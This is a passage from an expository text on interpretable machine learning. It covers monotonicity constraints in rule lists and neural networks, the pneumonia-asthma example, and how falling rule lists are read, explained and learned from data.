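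Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez apply monotonicity to neural networks. In their test network, the early layers are unrestricted and reduce the inputs to three learned features. All later weights are positive, so as a feature rises, the output can move only upward or, with a further step, only downward. One test was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. To find out what a learned feature represented, they looked at the people with the highest and lowest values. For one feature, the people with the highest values were mostly women who had never married, and those with the lowest were mostly married men.

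The output is therefore monotone in the learned features, but not necessarily in the original inputs. A reader knows which way each feature pushes the prediction but has to guess what the feature represents. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez also point out that the last layer of an ordinary neural network is already monotone in the features that feed into it. So almost any network satisfies some monotonicity constraint, but that doesn't make it interpretable. The constraint is useful only if the reader knows what the features mean.

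### What two neurologists would accept

Monotonicity may also make experts more willing to use a model. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997) tested this in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases* with rule lists that screen patients for early dementia. The data, from a registry of Alzheimer's patients, included each person's age, sex, education and answers to two common tests of memory and orientation. Doctors normally add up the errors on these tests and compare the total with a threshold.

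Pazzani and colleagues used a learning algorithm called FOCL, which found more accurate lists than the other rule and tree learners they tried, but some of its rules were odd. One list classified patients as normal if they had more than five years of education and knew neither the date nor the name of a nearby street. The next rule did the same for patients over 86 who needed more than two repetitions before they could recite an address. Pazzani and colleagues attribute the odd rules to chance patterns in small groups of patients, and to several conditions often fitting the data about equally well, which leaves the algorithm little basis for selecting the sensible one.

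They changed FOCL so that a user could declare a direction for each input. The algorithm then ignored every condition that contradicted that direction, such as one that counted a wrong answer as a sign of health. This makes the whole list monotone. As a patient's answers improve, each rule that predicts "normal" can only become easier to meet, and each rule that predicts "impaired" can only become harder.

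For the survey, they trained FOCL with and without these constraints on 16 random samples of 200 patients, which gave 32 lists. Two neurologists saw the lists in random order, on separate sheets of paper, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients. The accuracy figures come from a separate set of 50 trials.

| | Without constraints | With constraints |
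|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 90.6% | 90.7% |
| Conditions per list | 4.65 | 4.30 |
| Conditions in the wrong direction | 2.13 | 0 |
| Willingness, first neurologist | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Willingness, second neurologist | 0.25 | 2.38 |

The constraints did not reduce accuracy, and they raised both neurologists' ratings by more than two points. When Pazzani and colleagues deliberately reversed every constraint, accuracy fell only to 88.1%, so one could choose among many lists without losing much accuracy.

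There were only two raters, and the first had worked on the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and didn't know its aim, so the similar rise in that neurologist's ratings is more persuasive. An average of 2.38 out of 10 is still low.

The ratings also correlated more strongly with the number of violations (0.43 and 0.62 in magnitude) than with length, measured by the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). This is some evidence that shortness is not the main thing experts want, but all the lists were short, so length had little chance to affect the ratings.

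In *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), the same researchers added a second medical problem, assessing the risk of intellectual disability. The constrained rules were again at least as accurate as the others, and experts were on average more willing to use them.

Willingness to use a list differs from understanding it. The neurologists didn't have to apply the lists to patients or predict the lists' output, and the rule about the date and the nearby street is easy to follow. Ustun and Rudin borrow an example from Rüping, the statement that rhinoceroses can fly, which everyone understands but nobody believes. Yet their notion of interpretability includes how likely people are to use a model. This seems unwise, because a false model that agrees with experts' beliefs could then be more interpretable than a true one that surprises them.

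A monotone list can also be wrong. One of the constrained lists that Pazzani and colleagues print ends with a rule that anyone with more than 17 years of education is normal. The rule satisfies their constraint that impairment becomes less likely with more education, which they had given to FOCL. But the list would classify a retired professor as normal even if she got every screening question wrong.

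### When the data contradict the doctors

Sometimes a model violates experts' expectations because it has found a real pattern. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. A rule-learning system produced a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death than the general population.

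This contradicted medical expectation, but it was true of the patients in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher than average, so a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have endangered them.

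Whether the rule is right therefore depends on the question it is used to answer. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) says that a model with such patterns is good for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatment. Presumably the insurer wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, whereas the doctor wants to know what would happen without it.

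Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a linear model that predicts probabilities. The researchers still chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could see the weight and change it. They also knew ways to correct the neural networks for asthma, but worried about similar patterns they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received unusually aggressive care, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

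Caruana and colleagues later trained a readable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It adds up a separate curve for each input, plus a few terms for pairs of inputs. The model again associated asthma with lower risk. It also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with lower risk, perhaps for the same reason. A developer can delete such a term or redraw it by hand. In the 2022 talk, Caruana also uses monotonicity to correct the model's curve for patients over 100.

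If the developers had imposed monotonicity from the start, requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk, the dangerous rule would not have appeared, and doctors would probably have been happier with the model. But the data would still have favored a negative effect, so training would typically have set the effect of asthma to zero, the lowest value allowed. Patients with asthma would then have had the same predicted risk as similar patients without it, which is still too low for deciding whether to send them home. The constraint would also have hidden the clue that led the researchers to ask how hospitals treated these patients.

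This is a problem for a definition that lets experts choose the constraints. Rudin and colleagues insist that an interpretable model need not make people trust it and may instead give them reason to distrust it. A constraint that removes whatever experts would distrust makes it less likely that the model will give them such a reason. Developers can reduce the problem by first training the model without the constraint and investigating each violation before forbidding it. Pazzani and colleagues likewise thought that if accuracy ever required such violations, trying to explain them might lead to new medical insights.

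## Falling rule lists and how their order shortens the reader's work

The falling constraint is another restriction on a model's form, and the main argument for it is that it saves the reader time. Wang and Rudin say that sorting takes a lot of mental effort, and a doctor can skip it if the list already runs from the highest risk to the lowest. How much time this saves depends on the patient and on what the doctor wants to know.

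### When the reader can stop

Suppose a list has m rules with antecedents a₁ to aₘ, counted from the top, and predicted risks p₁ to pₘ, followed by a default rule with risk p₀. In Chen's definition, the list is falling if

p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₘ ≥ p₀

Each pⱼ is the risk for the cases that rule j captures, meaning those that meet aⱼ and none of the antecedents above it. Neighbouring rules may have equal risks.

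Suppose a doctor only wants to know whether a patient's predicted risk is above some threshold t. If rule k is the last rule with a risk above t, the doctor needs to check only the first k rules. Each of these rules has a risk above t, because risks never increase down the list, so if the patient matches any of them, her predicted risk is above t. If she matches none, a later rule applies, and every later rule has a risk of t or less. On the breast-mass list with a threshold of 50%, k is 4, so a doctor who finds no match in the first four rules can stop reading.

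In an ordinary rule list, the high-risk rules can be anywhere. If the risks run 20%, 70%, 10%, 60% and 5%, a doctor looking for patients above 50% also has to check the 20% and 10% rules, because a patient who meets the condition for 60% may match one of them first.

A slightly weaker constraint is not enough for early stopping. Goessling and Kang (2015), in *Directional Decision Lists*, require each rule's risk to be at least as high as the average risk of the cases left after it. Every falling rule list meets this constraint, but not every list that meets it is falling. Suppose 100 patients include 38 with the disease. Rule 1 captures 40 patients, of whom 20 are ill (50%), which leaves 60 patients with an average risk of 30%. Rule 2 captures ten of these, of whom seven are ill (70%), and the remaining 50 have a risk of 22%. Both rules meet the constraint, but risk rises from the first to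 the second, so a doctor with a threshold of 60% who stopped at the first rule would miss the seven ill patients in the second.

The stopping argument applies to predicted risks, and the true risks of new patients may not fall in the same order. In the breast-mass list, the predicted risk is 69.23% for rule 3 and 63.40% for rule 4, but the estimate for rule 3 is based on only 39 masses. The standard error of the difference is about eight percentage points, larger than the difference itself, so data from the next few hundred patients could easily reverse the order of the two rules.

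### The saving on the breast-mass list

The table shows what a doctor finds by reading only the top of the list. Each percentage is a share of either all 445 malignant masses or all 516 benign masses.

| Stop after | Patients found | Malignant masses | Benign masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| rule 1 | 230 | 196 (44%) | 34 (7%) |
| rule 2 | 294 | 246 (55%) | 48 (9%) |
| rule 3 | 333 | 273 (61%) | 60 (12%) |
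| rule 4 | 486 | 370 (83%) | 116 (22%) |
| rule 5 | 549 | 395 (89%) | 154 (30%) |
| rule 6 | 595 | 407 (91%) | 188 (36%) |

The top four rules cover 486 of the 961 patients and 370 of the 445 malignancies. A clinic that could see only half its patients this week would reach many more malignancies by choosing these 486 than by choosing a random half, which would contain about 223.

Another way to measure the saving is to count rule checks per patient, a version of what researchers call decision sparsity. A patient whom rule 3 captures takes three checks. A patient who reaches the default rule takes six, since the default has no antecedent to check. For the malignant masses the total is

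196×1 + 50×2 + 27×3 + 97×4 + 25×5 + 12×6 + 38×6 = 1,190

or 2.7 checks each. The same sum for the benign masses is 2,684, or 5.2 each. The average over all patients is 4.0, so the order saves work on malignant masses, while benign ones take more checks than average.

Stopping early saves more checks for benign masses than for malignant ones. If the doctor only cares whether the risk is above 50%, no mass needs more than four checks, and the average for benign masses falls from 5.2 to 3.7. The average for malignant masses falls only from 2.7 to 2.4, since most of them have already matched a rule by then.

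These savings shrink as the threshold drops. With a threshold of 15%, a doctor has to check all six rules before ruling a patient out. With a threshold of 10%, the list can't rule anyone out, because even the default rule has a risk of 10.38%. A doctor who wants to know which patients can safely go home therefore gets little from the order, and might prefer a list that starts with the lowest risks. An auditor who has to read every rule gains nothing from the order.

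When the outcome is rare, most patients end up near the bottom of the list. Wang and Rudin learned a list of eight rules and a default from 7,944 hospital patients, to predict which of them would be readmitted within 30 days. The first rule covers patients who have bed sores and have missed appointments, and their risk is 33.25%. The 3,031 patients who match no rule reach the default, where the risk is 0.88%. If we multiply each risk by the number of patients it applies to, we get about 750 readmissions. The readmitted patients take 3.6 checks on average, against 6.7 for the rest, and more than half of all patients take the full eight. A nurse who checks every patient on the ward will therefore spend most of the time confirming that rules don't apply, though two or three rules are enough to learn what a high-risk patient looks like.

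### Why a tree is harder to search

Chen (2020), in *Interpretability by Design*, argues that a falling rule list is easier to interpret than a decision tree because a tree's high-risk groups may be in different branches. For example, a tree that puts every patient through three yes/no questions has eight leaves, and their risks from left to right might be 80%, 15%, 10%, 65%, 5%, 70%, 20% and 10%. To describe the patients whose risk is above 50%, a reader has to scan all eight leaves to find the three high ones, then trace each back to the root.

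The tree is better for looking up one patient's risk. It needs only three questions for any patient, whereas the breast-mass list can take six rule checks, most of them with two conditions. Chen's argument is about a different task, finding the high-risk group.

The tree's layout is also part of its problem. A computer could write out each leaf as a rule, with the answers on its path as the antecedent, and sort the rules by risk. No patient can be in two leaves, so sorting doesn't change any predictions, and the result is a falling rule list. But every rule in it has three conditions. Wang and Rudin's rules have only one or two each, because a rule in their lists can depend on the rules above it having failed. This saves space, but the reader has more to remember.

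Some evidence suggests that people can choose whichever is more convenient, a list or a tree. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026) compares the two as models that make predictions for some cases and leave the rest to a black box. Across 13 datasets, it finds no evidence of a difference in performance when lists and trees handle the same share of cases. On the three largest datasets, the gap never exceeded 0.4 percentage points. The comparison used ordinary lists, so it doesn't show how much the falling constraint itself lowers performance.

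### Falling down the list and rising with an input

"Monotone" can describe a list whose risks fall from rule to rule or a model whose prediction moves in one direction as an input rises. Wang and Rudin call their constraint on falling risks much stronger than the usual one on individual inputs. Theirs may be harder to satisfy in practice, but neither constraint implies the other.

Chen's example of a falling rule list predicts which of 45,211 bank clients will sign up for a term deposit after a marketing campaign.

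| | Antecedent | Chance of signing up | Signed up | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. If | last campaign succeeded and no credit in default | 0.65 | 978 | 531 |
| 2. Else if | aged 60 to 99 and no credit in default | 0.28 | 434 | 1,113 |
| 3. Else if | aged 17 to 29 and no housing loan | 0.25 | 504 | 1,539 |
| 4. Else if | at least two contacts before this campaign and no housing loan | 0.23 | 242 | 794 |
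| 5. Else if | one contact in this campaign and no housing loan | 0.14 | 658 | 4,092 |
| 6. Else if | at least two contacts before this campaign and a university education | 0.13 | 108 | 707 |
| 7. Else | (everyone left) | 0.07 | 2,365 | 31,146 |

The predicted chances fall from the top of the list to the bottom, but they don't steadily rise or fall with age. Take a client with no housing loan, no credit in default and no contact before this campaign, whom the bank has called twice in this one. The client's predicted chance of signing up is 0.25 at age 25, 0.07 at 40 and 0.28 at 65. A bank has no reason to object to this, since young and old clients may well have more use for a deposit than people in between.

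(This list also saves less reading than the breast-mass list. Clients who signed up take 4.2 checks on average and the others 5.6, because 45% of those who signed up are in the default rule.)

For the reverse case, consider an invented list about breast masses:

- **If** the patient is under 45, the risk is 10%.
- **Else if** the margin is spiculated, the risk is 70%.
- **Else** the risk is 30%.

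Growing older never lowers a patient's risk here, and neither does a spiculated margin. The list is therefore monotone in both inputs, but its risks run 10%, 70%, 30%, so it doesn't fall. It can be rewritten:

- **If** the patient is 45 or over and the margin is spiculated, the risk is 70%.
- **Else if** the patient is 45 or over, the risk is 30%.
- **Else** the risk is 10%.

The new list falls and gives every patient the same risk as before. Whether a list falls therefore depends on how it is written, unlike feature monotonicity, which depends only on the predictions. An account of interpretability based only on a model's inputs and outputs can't distinguish the two lists. The new list also needs three conditions instead of two, so the falling order makes it slightly longer in this example.

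A falling rule list is also feature monotone if every condition sets a minimum or requires a warning sign, because raising any input can then only move a patient up the list, as age does in the breast-mass list. Chen's bank list does not meet this condition because its third rule sets a maximum age.

### The conditions a rule leaves out

The main objection to rule lists is that no rule after the first means what it appears to mean. Written out in full, rule k applies to a case only if

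not a₁, and not a₂, …, and not aₖ₋₁, and aₖ

which is the form that Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, use to encode a list for a computer. The page shows only the last part.

Goessling and Kang give an example of this problem, though they don't draw attention to it. They looked for conditions that pick out the passengers who died on the *Titanic*, and their algorithm chose "male adult", then "passenger in third class", then "adult in second class". The first condition has already removed the men, so the third covers only women. Someone who read only the third condition would think it covered both men and women in second class.

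The breast-mass list has a more dangerous case. Rule 6 gives a risk of 26.09% for a round mass in a patient of 60 or over. A 65-year-old whose round mass has a spiculated margin meets those conditions, but rule 2 applies first and gives her a risk of 78.13%. In full, rule 6 covers round masses *with margins that are neither spiculated nor ill-defined* in patients of 60 or over. A doctor who remembered only the printed version of rule 6 would underestimate her predicted risk by 52 percentage points.

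Here the missing part takes only a few words to add, but it can get much longer. An antecedent with two conditions fails if either condition fails, so if ten earlier rules each have two conditions on separate inputs, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways to choose one failed condition from each.

Falling order partly resolves the objection. A patient who meets a rule's conditions gets her prediction from that rule or an earlier one, and earlier rules have risks at least as high. Each rule, read alone, therefore gives a correct minimum for her predicted risk. A round mass in a patient aged 60 or over means a predicted risk of at least 26.09%, and an irregular shape means at least 63.40%. In an ordinary list, a rule read alone guarantees nothing about the predicted risk, because an earlier rule could have any risk.

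A minimum for the predicted risk may be all a doctor needs to decide whom to treat urgently, but it is less helpful for reassurance. A reader who forgets the earlier rules of a falling list can only underestimate the predicted risk, which is usually a worse mistake than overestimating it when the disease is cancer.

The minimum also applies only to the list's predictions. Suppose rule 1 captures ten patients, eight of them ill, and rule 2 captures ten more, five of them ill. The risks are 80% and 50%, so the list is falling. Now suppose the two healthy patients in rule 1 also meet the antecedent of rule 2, but the eight ill ones do not. Twelve patients then meet that antecedent, and all have a predicted risk of at least 50%, but only five of them (42%) are ill.

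If the reader needs only a yes or no, the objection nearly disappears. As in the Broward County list, rules that all predict the positive class can go in any order, and Goessling and Kang join them with "or". With a threshold of 50%, the breast-mass list gives a yes if the mass is irregular, or its margin is spiculated and the patient is 45 or over, or its margin is ill-defined and she is 60 or over. Rule 1 drops out because every mass it captures is irregular. The hidden conditions only determine how far above 50% the risk is. But a yes-or-no answer discards the ranking, which was the reason for using a falling list.

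### Finding a minimal reason

Like a path in a tree, a rule with all its hidden conditions written out may include conditions that don't affect the prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva therefore look for minimal sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that guarantee the prediction but would no longer do so if any one input were dropped.

A minimal reason need not be the smallest one. The smallest reason for the 52-year-old's risk being above 50% is the irregular shape of her mass. Her age and the mass's spiculated margin, the two features used in rule 2, together form another minimal reason.

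Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal reason for the output of every decision list unless one also exists for NP-complete problems. Such an algorithm does exist for decision trees. Lists are harder because of their hidden conditions. To check whether some inputs guarantee "malignant" in a tree, a computer confirms that the path to each benign leaf contradicts at least one of those inputs. In a list, it has to work out whether any case with those inputs could match a benign rule without matching any rule before it. With many rules, the number of possible combinations is enormous.

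Falling order makes half of this easy, because once the doctor has chosen a threshold, all the high-risk rules are at the top. A set of inputs guarantees a *low* risk if it contradicts at least one condition in each of those rules, which a computer can check one by one. The computer can start with all the patient's inputs and remove each one that isn't needed for the guarantee. For the 50-year-old with a round, smooth-edged mass, whose case took six checks, this leaves only the shape and the margin. The doctor can then say "Your mass is round and has a smooth edge," which is a much better explanation than listing six rules that didn't apply.

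Minimal reasons for a *high* risk remain hard to compute. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove a similar result for rule sets in which every rule predicts "positive" and the default predicts "negative", and a falling rule list cut at a threshold has exactly this form. The reader still gets a sufficient reason without further computation, because the antecedent of the rule that captured the patient guarantees a risk above the threshold. That antecedent may include unnecessary conditions, such as age in rule 1.

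A similar asymmetry affects advice about how to change a prediction. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* finds that the smallest change that would reverse a list's prediction is also hard to compute. In a falling list, however, a computer can find the smallest change that would raise a low risk above the threshold just by checking which high-risk rule the patient comes closest to meeting. To bring a high risk below the threshold, it has to find a change that makes all of those rules fail.

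Feature monotonicity helps more here than falling order does. *Explanations for Monotonic Classifiers* (Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues, 2021) gives a fast method for explaining any classifier that is monotone in all its inputs, even a black box. Its example is a student with 10 for a quiz, 10 for an exam, 5 for homework and 0 for an optional project. The final score is 30% quiz, 60% exam and 10% homework, or the project mark if that is higher, and a score of 9 or more earns an A.

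The method takes one input at a time and tries its lowest and highest values. If the quiz mark drops to 0, the score is 6.5 and the grade is a C, so the quiz has to stay in the reason. The exam has to stay too. If the homework mark drops to 0, the score is exactly 9 and the grade is still an A, so the homework can be left out, and so can the project. The minimal reason for the A is the quiz and the exam. Two predictions per input are enough because the model is monotonic, so no value between the extremes can give a grade outside their range.

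A falling rule list is feature monotone if every condition points toward higher risk, so this method works on such a list. Developers who want minimal reasons that are quick to compute therefore have grounds to require both the falling order and conditions that all point toward higher risk.

The hardness result matters less in practice than it sounds. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva trained 360 decision lists, each with 6 to 2,055 rules, on 72 datasets and used a logic solver to look for every minimal reason for every case. The solver finished each list within the half-hour limit. They left out recent algorithms for sparse lists, partly because those lists had only a couple of rules and were too simple to be of interest. A falling rule list that fits on a card is closer to those short lists, and its hidden conditions are difficult for a human reader rather than for a computer.

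### Fast-and-frugal trees

Psychologists independently developed the fast-and-frugal tree, which closely resembles a rule list. Its user answers one question at a time, and at least one answer to every question leads straight to a decision. *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox* defines the tree as an ordered sequence of cues and actions with a default action at the end, which makes it a decision list.

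In Phillips, Neth and colleagues (2017), in *FFTrees*, the example is a tree for heart disease:

- **If** a scan of blood flow to the heart shows a defect, the patient is at high risk.
- **Else if** the patient has chest pain of any of three listed types, the risk is low.
- **Else if** an x-ray test colours at least one major vessel, the risk is high.
- **Else** the risk is low.

The decisions alternate between high and low, so the tree doesn't fall. Phillips and colleagues call this a "zig-zag". They call a tree a "positive rake" if every early exit leads to "high risk". A falling rule list becomes a positive rake when a reader applies a threshold. A tree with four questions has eight possible exit patterns, and only the positive rake falls.

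According to Phillips and colleagues, a positive rake tends to miss few ill patients but raises many false alarms, because every question is another chance to be classed as high-risk. A zig-zag tree tends to balance the two errors. A reader of a falling rule list can partly control this balance by stopping earlier, which shortens the rake. Stopping the breast-mass list after rule 1 misses 56% of malignancies and flags 7% of benign masses, while stopping after rule 4 misses 17% and flags 22%.

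The heart tree can also be rewritten as a falling list: if the scan shows a defect, high risk; else if the chest pain is none of the three types *and* the x-ray test colours a vessel, high risk; else low risk. For a patient with a normal scan and one of the listed types of pain, the reader still needs only two pieces of information, provided they stop checking a rule as soon as one condition fails. The falling list doesn't shorten the reader's work here, but it puts everything about high risk at the top. Keller, Czienskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping*, wouldn't count it as a fast-and-frugal tree, because they don't allow a question to combine several attributes or the same attribute to come up twice. The breast-mass list breaks both restrictions.

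Phillips and colleagues measure the reader's work by the average number of cues used, where a cue is an input such as age. This can differ from the number of rules checked. The breast-mass list can take six checks but involves only four inputs, and a doctor who remembers the patient's age doesn't have to look it up again. The number of cues matters more if each input requires a costly test, while the number of checks matters more if the inputs are already on the screen.

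A model can be quick to read without identifying the right people. *Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* (2022) presents a tree for predicting confusion after surgery that uses 1.8 cues on average. Its first question, about the patient's other illnesses, captures 71 of the 99 patients who became delirious, a larger share than the 44% of malignancies captured by the first rule of the breast-mass list. But the question also flags over half of all 394 patients, and only about a third of those it flags became delirious, compared with a quarter of patients overall. By contrast, 85% of the masses captured by the first breast-mass rule are malignant. The delirium tree is quick mainly because it classifies so many patients as high-risk. *Translating predictive models into clinical practice*, a 2026 study with updated trees for delirium, still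 prefers the tree with fewer cues when several perform about equally well, which seems sensible as long as performance comes first.

To test whether early exits help people, Keller and colleagues asked 186 volunteers, nearly all without military experience, to classify vehicles approaching a simulated checkpoint as hostile or not. Each person used a fast-and-frugal tree with three questions, a complete tree that always asked all three, or a table of the eight possible combinations. All three aids gave the same answers. If the eight combinations were equally common, the fast-and-frugal tree would need an average of 1.75 questions per vehicle instead of three.

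People learned the fast-and-frugal tree a little faster and made errors with it 10.1% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the complete tree and 13.1% for the table. Their memory of the three formats differed more. In a surprise test about 15 minutes later, 93.5% of people who had used the fast-and-frugal tree reproduced it perfectly, compared with 79.0% for the complete tree and 48.4% for the table.

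This is good evidence for short models with early exits, but not for falling order. The tree first classifies vehicles with several occupants as not hostile. It then classifies the remaining vehicles as hostile if they fail to slow down, and after that if they show other signs of a threat. The predicted danger therefore rises after the first exit, yet people still found this tree the easiest of the three to remember.

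## How a falling rule list is learned from data

A falling rule list can be made by taking rules from an existing algorithm and sorting them from highest risk to lowest. Wang and Rudin expect such a list to predict poorly, because the algorithm selected its rules for a different purpose.

Sorting rules by their individual risks may not even produce a falling list. Suppose rule A fits 100 patients, 80 of them ill (80%), rule B fits 100, 70 of them ill (70%), and rule C fits 50, 30 of them ill (60%). The sorted order is A, B, C. But 80 of B's patients, 60 of them ill, also fit A, which comes first. This leaves B with 20 patients, 10 of them ill. If C's patients fit neither A nor B, the risks in the list are 80%, 50% and 60%. Swapping B and C fixes the order, but B still adds very little because A has already captured most of its patients.

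Wang and Rudin tried this with an algorithm called nFoil, which supplied eight rules for the breast masses. They sorted these rules by risk, and they also let their own method choose and order them. Both versions ranked the masses clearly worse than a falling rule list built from a stock of 43 candidates, so the order was not the only problem. (On a dataset of spam emails, however, the sorted rules did just as well.)

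Ordinary tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they take whichever split looks best at the moment. This doesn't suit falling lists either, because the best-looking first rule may leave behind cases with a higher average risk than its own, and then no choice of later rules can make the list fall. An algorithm therefore has to choose the rules and their order together. Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026), in *Falling Trees*, know of only two algorithms that do this for falling rule lists, one by Wang and Rudin and one by Chen. Both begin with a set of candidate antecedents.

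### Mining the candidates

Rule mining searches for combinations of conditions that many cases meet. Both methods use an algorithm called FP-growth ("frequent pattern growth"). It takes a table of yes/no entries, so someone first has to split numbers such as age into ranges. The algorithm doesn't need to count every combination, because adding a condition can never increase the number of cases that fit. If few masses are lobular, then few are both lobular and of low density.

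Wang and Rudin kept antecedents that had at most two conditions and matched at least 5% of the cases. They coded the breast-mass data as 13 yes/no conditions, which allow 91 antecedents (13 single conditions and 78 pairs), and 43 of these met the 5% minimum. The minimum counts every case that matches an antecedent, including cases that an earlier rule captures, so rule 3 of the breast-mass list can capture only 39 masses, or 4% of the data.

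A fixed minimum can exclude useful antecedents when the outcome is rare. Only 5,289 of the 45,211 bank clients signed up for a deposit, so Chen kept antecedents that fitted at least 10% of the clients who signed up or at least 10% of those who didn't. This gave 276 candidates. The first rule of the bank list, about clients for whom the last campaign succeeded, covers 18% of the clients who signed up but only 3% of all clients, so a 5% minimum would have excluded it.

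Mining limits what the finished list can contain. If three conditions matter only in combination, or if the important age is 52 but the age ranges break at 45 and 60, a later search cannot find the pattern. The number of possible lists is still huge. The 43 candidate rules for the breast masses can form 4.4 billion ordered lists of six rules, and the bank's 276 can form about 420 trillion.

### Wang and Rudin's Bayesian method

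A Bayesian method gives every possible model a prior probability, which expresses what the user expects or prefers before seeing the data. It multiplies this prior by the likelihood, which is the probability that the model assigns to the outcomes in the data. The product, once rescaled, is the model's posterior probability. Wang and Rudin look for the falling rule list with the highest posterior probability.

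Their prior describes an imaginary process that generates a list at random:

1. Draw the number of rules from a Poisson distribution, whose average λ the user chooses.
2. Draw that many antecedents from the mined stock, without repeats. The user can give some antecedents a better chance than others.
3. Draw the numbers that determine the risks.

Wang and Rudin set λ to 8 and gave every antecedent the same prior chance of being chosen. With this λ, a list of eight rules is about 880 times as probable as a list of 20 before the data are considered. A longer list can still end up more probable if it fits the data much better. The learned breast-mass list has six rules.

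The third step guarantees the falling order. Each list has a positive number K, which is the odds for the default rule, and a factor γ of at least 1 for each of its m rules. The odds for rule j are

oddsⱼ = K × γⱼ × γⱼ₊₁ × … × γₘ

and the risk is odds ÷ (1 + odds). In other words, the odds start at K in the default rule and grow by one factor at each step up the list. Here is an invented list with three rules, where K is 0.25 and the factors from top to bottom are 6, 1 and 2:

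| | Factor | Odds | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | 6 | 0.5 × 6 = 3 | 75% |
| Rule 2 | 1 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Rule 3 | 2 | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33% |
| Default rule | | 0.25 | 20% |

A factor of 1 gives a rule the same risk as the rule below it, and any larger factor gives it a higher risk. The computer can therefore adjust K and the factors without checking that the risks stay in order.

The order of the antecedents may still not match the risks observed in the data. Suppose rule 2 captures 100 patients, of whom 20 are ill, and rule 3 captures another 100, of whom 40 are ill. Matching these rates would require a factor below 1 for rule 2, but the minimum is 1. Leaving the prior aside, the best available fit gives both rules a risk of 30%. The likelihood is lower than it would be with risks of 20% and 40%, so a list with the antecedents in a better order will usually score higher.

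Once the antecedents and their order are fixed, it is fairly easy to find good values for K and the factors. Choosing the antecedents and their order is harder, and is done by simulated annealing. Each step of the search picks at random whether to swap two rules or to replace, add or remove one.

A single move can change much of the list. If the computer removed rule 2 from the breast-mass list, the 64 masses in that rule would fall through to later rules and change those rules' risks. After every move, the computer therefore has to refit K and the factors before it can score the new list.

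It always accepts a list that scores at least as well as the current one. It accepts a worse list with probability

exp(−(E_new − E_old) ÷ T)

where E is minus the logarithm of the posterior probability (up to a constant) and T is called the temperature. At a temperature of 1, this is simply the ratio of the two posterior probabilities, so the computer accepts a list that is half as probable half the time, and one that is a hundredth as probable one time in a hundred.

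The term "annealing" comes from metalworking, where it means cooling a metal slowly. A typical annealing search lowers the temperature until it rarely accepts a list worse than the current one. For their real datasets, though, Wang and Rudin kept the temperature at 1 for all 5,000 steps, for simplicity, they say. In that many steps, the search can visit fewer than one in 800,000 of the possible six-rule lists for the breast masses. It relies on good lists being similar to other good lists.

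To test the method, Wang and Rudin generated artificial data from lists they had made up. Each true list had five rules, drawn from 100 random candidates, and its risks fell in roughly even steps from 84% to 14%. They repeated the test 100 times for each sample size and counted how many edits separated the list they found from the true one. The average number of edits fell as the samples grew, which is encouraging. But the test was easier than real data in one respect, because the candidates were independent of each other, whereas mined antecedents often overlap heavily, as "irregular shape" and "irregular shape and age ≥ 60" do.

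The same approach can also sample many lists at random, each in proportion to its posterior probability. Chen counts this as an advantage of the Bayesian method, because averaging the predictions of many lists accounts for uncertainty about which list is right. But the average of a thousand lists is too long to fit on a card that a doctor could carry.

### Chen's optimization method

Chen replaces the posterior probability with a cost that the user can state in terms of mistakes. Each rule's risk is simply the share of positive cases among the training cases it captures, and the aim is to minimize

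(w × missed positives + false alarms) ÷ n + C × number of rules

subject to the falling constraint. Here n is the number of training cases, w is how many false alarms are as bad as one missed positive, and C is the cost of a rule. For the bank, a missed client means lost revenue, while a false alarm costs little more than a few phone calls, so w should be well above 1.

To count mistakes, the method needs a threshold above which it predicts "positive". The best one follows from w. Suppose w is 7 and a rule captures 100 clients, of whom 13 would sign up. Calling them all produces 87 false alarms, and calling none costs 7 × 13 = 91, so the bank should call. If only 12 would sign up, calling costs 88 and not calling costs 84. In general, predicting "positive" for a group with risk p is cheaper when 1 − p < wp, which means

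p > 1 ÷ (1 + w)

With w = 7 the threshold is 12.5%, and with w = 1 it is 50%. The 10% cut-off for ovarian surgery corresponds to w = 9.

C is the penalty for adding a rule to the list. In most of Chen's runs on the bank data it was 0.000001, less than a twentieth of the penalty for one false alarm, so it did little more than break ties. At C = 0.01, each rule has to reduce weighted mistakes by at least 452, and the list shrank from six rules to four. At C = 0.1, each has to reduce them by at least 4,521, and only one rule was left. It gives clients with no housing loan whom the bank contacted by mobile phone a 20% chance of signing up, and everyone else an 8% chance.

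### Discarding lists before they are finished

Chen's algorithm builds a list from the top, one rule at a time, then starts again and keeps the best list. It did this 3,000 times in the comparison with the Bayesian method. It chooses each rule at random, but is more likely to choose antecedents that have a high risk or capture a large share of the remaining positive cases. The search is efficient because a candidate has to pass tests before it can be chosen.

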